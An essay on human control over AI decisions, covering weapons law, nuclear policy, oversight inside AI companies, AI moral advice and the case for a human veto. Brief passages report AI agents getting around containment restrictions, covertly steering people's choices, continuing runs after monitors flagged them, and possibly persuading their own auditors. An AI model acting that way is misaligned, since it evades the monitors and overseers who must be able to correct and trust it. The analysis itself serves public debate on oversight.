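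Some senators want to put limits into law. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a proposal that would require supervision by human operators, ways to intervene or end an attack, manual fail-safes and records of how a system selected its targets. These requirements are more useful than a call for "appropriate" human judgment, especially the records, which would let an investigator reconstruct what the operator could have known. The Senate's defence bill would also bar the military from planning attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* found that the bill didn't define that judgment. The bill hadn't reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it.

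### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, which was already supplying its Claude models to the US military, tried to reserve a military decision for people by contract. It refused to allow the models' use in fully autonomous weapons or in mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a statement on 26 February. He said that today's AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. Better technology could therefore remove his objection, but it would not remove the Red Cross's objection to handing life-and-death decisions to machines.

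The Pentagon said it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, but it wouldn't let a supplier set the limits. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a separate designation.

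The government had a reasonable point about authority. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and if suppliers decide which lawful operations an army may carry out, they take over a public decision. But refusing to sell software for a job it can't do reliably is different from commanding an army. The government's case would also have been stronger if the public rule had been clear. The rule required only "appropriate levels of human judgment", so a company that doubts its product has good reason to ask for something more definite.

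OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agreement included "human responsibility for the use of force", including for autonomous weapons. That is a weaker condition than requiring a human decision, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that selected its own target.

### The weapons talks in Geneva

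The same disagreement has held up the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Countries use different phrases for human involvement. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists "appropriate human oversight" for Britain, "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO, and "meaningful human control" for a group of 42 states.

The negotiators' draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), combines some of this language into "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. It allows such weapons if people keep control in other ways, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. People must also be able to switch the weapon off in time, or it must be able to disable itself. The weapon must not significantly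 change its mission without human intervention.

So under the draft, people must set the limits of an attack but don't have to choose each target. The draft also keeps states and individuals responsible for their decisions about these weapons, and they can't transfer that responsibility to machines.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) argues that the negotiators' draft should explicitly ban weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. It also objects that they deleted a requirement for a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for using it. The deletion matters because choosing where to release a weapon gives a commander little control if they can't predict what it will do. But the draft still requires that those responsible can adequately anticipate the weapon's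 effects.

None of this is binding. On 21 November 2026, the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave themselves two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the countries' experts may recommend whether it should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed negotiations the month before.

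The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block an agreement, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel. Countries that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions avoided the consensus rule by writing separate treaties in 1997 and 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined those treaties, and they could well stay out of a separate treaty on autonomous weapons too.

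### Nuclear weapons

Rival powers have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement rather than a treaty, and neither country accepted inspections. The Senate's defence bill would make part of the statement US law by forbidding the military to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

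Neither side gives up much by agreeing to leave the decision to start a nuclear war to people, because a state gains little by letting a machine make it and could be destroyed as a result. An air-defence crew that waits for approval, however, may lose the base it is defending.

Reserving the launch decision for people does not cover the warning systems that inform it. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. His judgment came at the prediction stage, before any decision about whether to launch. If software had passed the warning up without him, Soviet leaders would still have had the final say, but with much worse information. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further than the Lima statement by committing the US to keep a human in the loop for actions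 critical to *informing* the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

### Decisions inside AI companies

AI companies also make consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model or relax the monitoring of their own AI agents. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) examined what the public can find out about who makes these decisions. The researchers work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. "Handoff" is their term for the gradual delegation of AI research and development to AI agents.

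According to public sources, people such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committee members still set the general direction of research and make the major go/no-go decisions. But Pistillo and colleagues couldn't establish which decisions the companies have committed to reserve for people however capable their agents become. Anthropic, for example, is considering mandatory human approval of "certain decisions" but hasn't said which ones.

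A decision isn't reserved for people just because they currently make it. A company may leave a decision to people today because its agents aren't good enough yet, then hand it to them next year without breaking any promise. Companies are under commercial pressure to do so because each approval they remove speeds up the work. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

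Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Software filters the flags first, so the 50 aren't a random sample, and reviewing so few is less careless than it sounds. But if an incident produced 5,000 flags that all needed a person's review, clearing them at the usual pace would take nearly two years, though staff would presumably work faster in an emergency.

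Even a fast human response can be slow compared with an agent. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before it was stopped.

A person may also formally approve a decision that an AI system has in effect made. AI agents now summarise, filter and analyse the results of safety evaluations. An executive who approves a release based on those summaries has the same problem as a doctor who sees only options A and B on the screen. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had been covertly told to favour. The figure means little unless we know how often they would have chosen that option anyway, but it shows why a list of decisions reserved for people wouldn't be enough.

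They propose that companies report which decisions they reserve for people, how often those people reject deliberately flawed proposals, and any case in which an agent made a reserved decision itself. The last matters because agents have already got around restrictions meant to contain them. Publishing the list of reserved decisions is the easiest place to start, and it would help outsiders hold a company to account if it later removed one.

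### What the reserved decisions have in common

Most of these rules protect people from serious losses, which can happen when an insurer refuses treatment, an employer takes away someone's livelihood, a lender refuses a loan, the police detain someone or a soldier kills. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation states the idea most broadly, calling for "final human determination" when a decision may involve life and death or is irreversible or hard to reverse. By that standard, a doctor would have to choose between A and B. But the Recommendation isn't binding, so A's family couldn't sue a hospital for ignoring it.

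The firmest rules on human involvement do not cover the most harmful decisions, such as those to kill. A warehouse worker in California has a clearer claim to human involvement before losing a job than anyone has before a missile strike, even though the strike is irreversible and an employer can rehire the worker and pay the lost wages.

Speed and competition help explain this pattern. Lawmakers have reserved decisions for people most firmly where waiting does little harm and a court can enforce the rule. A Californian insurer, for example, can hire more physicians, and its rivals in the state have to do the same. Armies, however, fear that an enemy will not wait for human approval, and AI companies fear the same of their competitors. A nuclear launch is the exception, because the harm is so extreme that rivals agree to keep the decision with people even without a court.

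The rules also differ in how much they require a person to do:

| Rule | Must a person make each decision? | What must people do? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Yes, to refuse care as unnecessary | Consider the patient's history and circumstances | In force since January 2025 |
| California's firing law | AI may not decide alone | Take part in the dismissal | Signed 30 September 2026 |
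| GDPR Article 22 | Yes, with three exceptions | Review on request under two of the exceptions | In force, with changes proposed |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No, except for remote identification | Understand the system and be able to override or stop it | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Yes, if irreversible or life-and-death | Make the final determination | Non-binding, adopted in 2021 |
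| US Directive 3000.09 | No | Exercise "appropriate" judgment | 2023 version, with an update ordered in June 2026 |
| UN draft on autonomous weapons | No | Set limits and remain responsible | Not agreed, with talks due to run to 2028 |
| Biden–Xi statement | Yes, for nuclear use | Control the decision | Political statement from 2024 |

SB 1120 comes closest to requiring real human involvement, because it names the evidence a physician has to consider. The EU guidelines on Article 22 require a reviewer who can change the result, and the AI Act will require one with training and support. A reviewer can meet all these conditions for good oversight and still miss most errors. Singapore's voluntary framework at least advises organisations to audit whether human approval works.

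Regulators already test human checks in other fields. Pistillo and colleagues note that clinical laboratories in the United States must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions. An insurance regulator could similarly add invented claims to a physician's queue, including some that the software recommends refusing even though the patient's history plainly supports them. A physician who approved those refusals in a few seconds would be complying with SB 1120 only on paper.

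## Should humans keep the final say if AI reasons better about ethics?

Bail algorithms compete with judges at predicting facts, such as who will miss a court date. Human primacy is harder to defend if an AI system also makes better moral judgements than people do, because giving people the final say might then leave their moral mistakes uncorrected.

In 1800, American slaveholders held nearly 900,000 people in slavery. If a machine had advised Congress that year to free them all, most members would have refused, and a rule giving humans the final say would have let Congress do so.

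Part of the fault lay in which humans had the final say. Enslaved people knew slavery was wrong without a machine's help, and Congress would have decided differently if enslaved people had been able to vote. But some victims can't speak for themselves. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) lists keeping chimpanzees in cages among the practices that later generations might regard as crimes. Chimpanzees can't vote, so somebody else has to identify the wrong, and a machine might identify it before humans do.

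Estlund would object that better judgement doesn't give the machine a right to rule. But the challenge remains that people with authority should perhaps choose to follow the machine's judgement.

### An adviser that uses your own values

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) make a modest proposal for moral help from machines in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*. They start from the fact that people often fail to meet their own moral standards. For example, someone who cares about animals may buy the wrong eggs because she has no time in the supermarket to research farms.

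Their adviser would learn a user's principles, either directly or by asking what she thinks is right in various situations. It would then gather the relevant facts and rank her options by how well they fit her principles. Its advice would always take the form "if these are your principles, this is what you ought to do." She could take the advice or ignore it.

A doctor who believes that age shouldn't affect who gets an intensive-care bed might learn from an AI adviser that her hospital's life-years formula favours the young. She would then have to give up either the formula or the principle. Giubilini and Savulescu think advice that seems wrong can be useful in this way. In their example, the adviser tells a utilitarian, who wants to do as much good as possible for everyone, to give half his income to charity. He might decide to give a third, or conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding.

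An adviser that works from the user's values would also serve a psychopath. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore propose that experts build in basic moral filters, such as one that stops the adviser from ever recommending killing or stealing. They accept that these filters would make it unreliable in the rare cases where killing is justified.

The adviser preserves human primacy because the user always decides. For the same reason, it only partly answers the challenge from slavery. It could have told a slaveholder in 1800 that he was betraying his belief that all men are created equal. But if he had sincerely believed that some people were born to serve, it would have helped him act on that belief unless its filters prevented it. They might not have, because experts of 1800 would have chosen them.

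### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky, who has long worked on making very powerful AI safe, made a far more ambitious proposal. He begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Handing Fred box A would follow his decision but not his *volition*, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts.

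Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition applies this to everybody. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act where those wishes agreed and leave options open where they didn't. The slaveholder's actual opinion would count for little if he would have abandoned it with more knowledge and reflection. Yudkowsky hopes extrapolation brings out the best in people, but admits he isn't sure.

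He includes some caution in the design. The machine should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and should be most reluctant to do things that people today couldn't understand. If people's extrapolated wishes are too chaotic to predict, it should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

Yudkowsky thinks this leaves humanity in charge of its own future, because everything the machine does comes from human wishes. People alive at the time might disagree, since the machine could overrule their actual decisions. He considers having a "Last Judge", someone who would inspect the predicted outcome first and approve or reject it. But he also asks, "should the past have a veto over the future?" A Last Judge from 1800 might have rejected the America of 2000. Yudkowsky says some Americans of 1800 would have been horrified to see that federal law had ended slavery,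 and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

Yudkowsky allows much less between human beings. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept that, because people are bad at working out what others would want and too eager to interfere. He thinks different precautions suit a machine, but his own rule is to trust nothing until you have seen it work better than you do. Arbital's later explanation, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, says the proposal is only for people who are "extremely confident" that they can align an AI with complicated goals.

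That condition is very hard to meet. In Conn's interviews, Roman Yampolskiy also said that people are content with machine decisions they would have made themselves with enough intelligence, data and time. But he added that nobody has worked out how to identify the decisions that fail this test.

### Good ratings and good advice

Danica Dillion and her co-authors had 900 people rate advice from GPT-4o and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, his New York Times column. Participants rated the model's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. Ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. When the work was still a preprint, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution in Scientific American about such studies, given how difficult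 the column's questions are.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that GPT-4o might have seen some of the columns in training. For their own study, they used GPT-4 and chose 20 dilemmas published after its release. They also showed the model one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style, and recruited academics and clergy as well as business students and members of the public.

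When participants saw one piece of advice at a time, they rated it about equally useful whichever source it came from. When they saw advice from both sources without knowing which was which, they chose the AI's in 57% of cases. The experts chose it in 55.5% of cases, but there were too few of them to conclude much from this.

In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues asked some participants in advance whose advice they would want, and 72.6% of choices favoured a human. The share was 53.2% among people who read both pieces of advice with the sources labelled, and 46.3% among those who read them without labels. Reluctance to take moral advice from a machine is therefore weak protection against bad advice, because much of that reluctance disappears once people read advice they like.

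All of these results measure what people think of the advice, and people can rate advice highly even when it is wrong. In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who had written them and preferred GPT-4's to those of undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes that preference to the writing style.

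Research has also found flaws in the moral advice that AI gives. People often judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes research in which language models showed this bias more strongly than people did. The models also had a yes–no bias that people didn't have, so the wording of a question could affect their advice. A model that leans towards "no" may advise someone against reporting a colleague and also against keeping quiet about him. At least one of those answers is wrong on any moral theory. Maier, one of the researchers, warned that advice can be compelling without being sound.

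GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models now, and newer ones may well give better advice. Higher ratings wouldn't show that they do.

### Can anyone take moral understanding on trust?

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills gives a reason not to defer on moral questions, even to a source that is right. In her example, Eleanor enjoys meat but has realised that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her.

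Hills accepts that Eleanor now *knows* that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't *understand* why. To understand, she would need to be able to explain the reasons in her own words, reach the conclusion from them herself, and do the same in similar cases. If someone offers her a leather coat, she has to call her friend again. Hills also thinks that an action deserves full moral credit only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right, and Eleanor doesn't know what those are.

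Lange's default of deferring to a reliable system doesn't conflict with this, because that default concerns facts. But a doctor who accepts that B *should* have the bed without knowing why can't explain the decision to A's family or tell whether the same reasoning applies to the next patient.

Eleanor could avoid the problem by asking her friend for reasons and judging them herself. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested whether people do this with AI. They gave participants everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others, and measured how much advice changed their answers.

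- In the first study, participants rated a human philosopher as more trustworthy than an AI, but supposed AI advice changed their minds just as much.
- In the second, participants first dealt with a chatbot that gave either sensible or inappropriate, rambling advice. Its earlier performance made no difference to how persuasive it was afterwards.
- In the third, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons at all. Absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

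Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer when a particular answer seems good enough. That is worrying if Hills is right, but the dilemmas they used were simple. People already know why they should pick up litter, for example, so a recommendation given without reasons may have reminded them of reasons they already had.

Hills's argument is strongest when someone is deciding how to live her own life, and weaker when the delay harms other people. A member of Congress who voted for abolition in 1800 only because a machine recommended it would have deserved less credit than a convinced abolitionist, but the people he helped to free would have been just as free. Still, a legislature that always deferred would lose the ability to notice when the machine was wrong.

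### There is no agreed test

To show that a machine has better moral judgement than people, somebody has to decide which answers are right. The easiest way is to compare its answers with people's, but this measures whether it agrees with people, not whether it is right. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) gives the example of a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematics questions. It would reproduce all their common mistakes, such as believing that division always makes a number smaller. A moral adviser trained and marked in the same way on the opinions of American legislators in 1800 would have learned to approve of slavery, and would have been marked wrong for condemning it.

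Experts don't provide a neutral standard either. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program for medical dilemmas. A professional ethicist scored the possible responses to each dilemma on four duties, such as respecting the patient's autonomy, and said which response was right. The program then looked for a rule that fitted all of her verdicts. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it predicted what its trainer would have advised. Ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole theories, so a program with a different trainer would have given different advice.

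Some doubt that moral expertise exists. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that proposals for artificial moral experts assume it does, and that this assumption still has to be examined in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and how anyone could know them.

Partial tests are possible, however. The philosopher Roderick Firth described an ideal moral observer as fully informed, impartial, dispassionate and consistent. A hospital could test for some of these traits by checking an adviser's facts, swapping patients' names or races to see whether the advice changes, and asking the same question in opposite forms. These checks would expose many bad advisers without first settling which moral theory is right. But an adviser that tries to save the most lives and one that tries to save the most years of life could both pass and still recommend different patients for the last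 bed.

A supporter of AI judgement can reply that people have never had an agreed test of one another's moral judgement. Nearly everyone now accepts that the abolitionists judged better than the slaveholders, though there was no consensus to prove it at the time. The lack of a test therefore doesn't show whether people or machines are wiser, but it does mean that people might be unable to recognise a wiser machine. Susan Schneider, a philosopher interviewed by Conn, didn't know how people could trust a system vastly smarter than they are, because the usual methods of verification seem to fail.

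### The veto as insurance

The most practical argument for a human final say is that if nobody can be sure a system's values are good, people can keep a veto in case they aren't. The downside of keeping that veto can be calculated.

Consider only the cases in which people and the system disagree. Let *q* be the share in which the system is right, *W* the cost of letting it take a wrong action, and *B* the cost of blocking a right one. A blanket veto stops every action that people disagree with. For each disagreement, it saves (1 − *q*) × *W* on average and costs *q* × *B*, so it pays only if:

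*W* / *B* > *q* / (1 − *q*)

If people override the system every time they disagree with it, and it is right in 95 of 100 disagreements, they stop 5 wrong actions and 95 right ones. The veto is then worthwhile only if a wrong action does more than 19 times as much harm as blocking a right one. This is the earlier condition for useful overrides, with the harm from each kind of mistake included.

| Share of disagreements in which the system is right | A wrong action must cost more than |
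|---|---|
| 80% | 4 times as much |
| 90% | 9 times as much |
| 95% | 19 times as much |
| 99% | 99 times as much |

In the bed case, either kind of mistake might lead to about one death. If so, and if the AI is right in 95% of disagreements, a blanket veto would be a terrible policy because it would lose about 95 lives for every 5 it saved.

This result can reverse when a decision can't be undone. In a reversible case, the system might recommend a new rule for allocating beds across a region, which would save two lives a month if the system is right and lose two a month if it is wrong. Whether people block a good rule or allow a bad one, they take six months to notice and correct the mistake. Either mistake loses 12 lives, so the veto isn't worthwhile.

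If the recommendation were instead a 20-year contract that nobody could cancel, a bad rule would cause 480 deaths, while wrongly blocking a good one would still cause 12. The ratio is 40, well above the break-even ratio of 19. Over 100 disagreements, the veto would prevent 2,400 deaths and cause 1,140.

But if people need two years to recognise a good rule, each wrongly blocked contract leads to 48 deaths, the ratio falls to 10, and the veto does more harm than good. The veto is worth having only when people can change their minds fairly quickly. Slavery in the United States lasted until 1865, and for someone who died enslaved in 1840, blocking abolition in 1800 was as irreversible as any action a machine could have taken.

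**Doubt about the 95%** also changes the threshold if it changes the average. If the true figure is equally likely to be 92% or 98%, the average is still 95% and the threshold for a single decision is still 19. But the true figure could be much further below 95% than above it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the figure is right and a 10% chance that testing missed bad values that make the system right in only 20% of disagreements. The average is then 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%, and the threshold falls from 19 to 7.

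A short record leaves a lot of room for such doubt. If the system has been right in 19 of 20 disagreements, its true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%, which would lower the threshold to 3. Somebody also has to judge that it was right those 19 times, and the test for that is still missing. People have to decide how bad each mistake would be too, and a system with better values might reject their estimates.

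The argument for a human veto is strongest when the decision is about the system's own power. If people wait another year before giving a trustworthy system more freedom, they lose a year of whatever good it would have done, but if they give an untrustworthy system permanent control, nobody can correct any of its later mistakes.

### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

Anthropic mainly relies on the insurance argument in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It acknowledges that training is imperfect and that a model could have bad values without knowing it, so it asks Claude to put not undermining legitimate human oversight ahead of its other ethical values when the two conflict. Claude may object openly and refuse to help with something it considers wrong, but it shouldn't lie to the people overseeing it, sabotage their work, or resist being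 shut down or retrained.

Anthropic asks its models not to resist human oversight, even though it accepts that resisting might be right in some cases. This priority applies to the current period of AI development, and Anthropic expects to give its models more autonomy as trust in them grows. It treats giving AI high-stakes power that can't be taken back as a much more serious step.

OpenAI's Model Spec, in its editions of late 2025, puts more weight on who may give instructions. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developers who build products on its models, then the user's. A model shouldn't pursue goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown, or take it upon itself to enforce morality. OpenAI also states the general principle that humanity should control how people use AI and how its behaviour is shaped. It sets no end date for this control and no test that a model could pass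 to be released from it, so the principle looks more like a standing one than a temporary precaution, although OpenAI revises the document often.

If a model had better moral judgement than people, Anthropic's reasons for oversight would weaken as evidence of this built up. That evidence would not affect OpenAI's principle in the same way, because people might want control of AI even if they expected to decide less wisely than it would.

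Neither document guarantees what a model will do. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against their developers' published rules, with each company's own model judging the answers. Anthropic's model complied 81.6% of the time and OpenAI's 75.9%. GPT-4.1 scored below its average on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation.

These tests used older models and earlier documents, including Anthropic's 2023 constitution. Some of the failures were also doubtful. For example, the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR because a rule limited the models to generic advice in emergencies. Even so, a formal veto protects people only if the system obeys it when it is sure that they are wrong.

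### May an AI argue as long as it doesn't impose?

One compromise is to let AI argue for its moral views as forcefully as it likes but leave the decision to people. Anthropic's constitution takes this approach, saying that if Claude comes to see further than people do, it should use legitimate argument to help them see further too. Abolitionists without a vote in Congress similarly had to rely on persuasion. The compromise also fits Hills's view, because someone who is convinced by reasons can understand the conclusion.

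It works only if people find good arguments more convincing than bad ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. In its experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than they did.

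Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. AI was also better at getting people to act. When participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05) to whether people felt that their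 partner had made things up.

Letting an AI system argue its case improves the human veto only to the extent that the system is more persuasive when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose people start by opposing the system in 100 disagreements, and it is right in 95 of them. If it persuades them 48% of the time in both kinds of case, they still block about 49 right actions and 2.6 wrong ones. They use the veto less often, but the ratio of right to wrong actions blocked is still 19 to 1, so they are no better at telling which actions to block. If it persuades them 60% of the time when it is right and 20% when it is wrong, they block 38 right actions and 4 wrong ones, and the ratio falls to 9.5 to 1.

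The 48% figure shouldn't be used to predict what would happen in a hospital. The participants were paid volunteers discussing British policies with strangers, and the AI was instructed to persuade them. A doctor who knows her patient would probably be harder to persuade than someone with a mild opinion about a tax.

The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, when the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A legislature that waits several months before it votes therefore has some protection, unless its members keep talking to the AI in the meantime. A doctor who must allocate a bed tonight would decide while the effect was strongest.

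Slower and shorter messages would reduce AI's advantage, though these experiments didn't test whether they lead to better decisions. Limiting length would also hinder an AI that was right. Fact-checkers could catch false claims about survival rates, but they couldn't determine whether the number of survivors matters more than the years of life saved.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with bad goals could also persuade the people meant to audit it. The doctor with the veto faces the same risk if the system she is meant to check is her only source of arguments about who should get the bed. She would need to consult a colleague who hasn't been talking to it, or at least hear the case for the other patient from another source.
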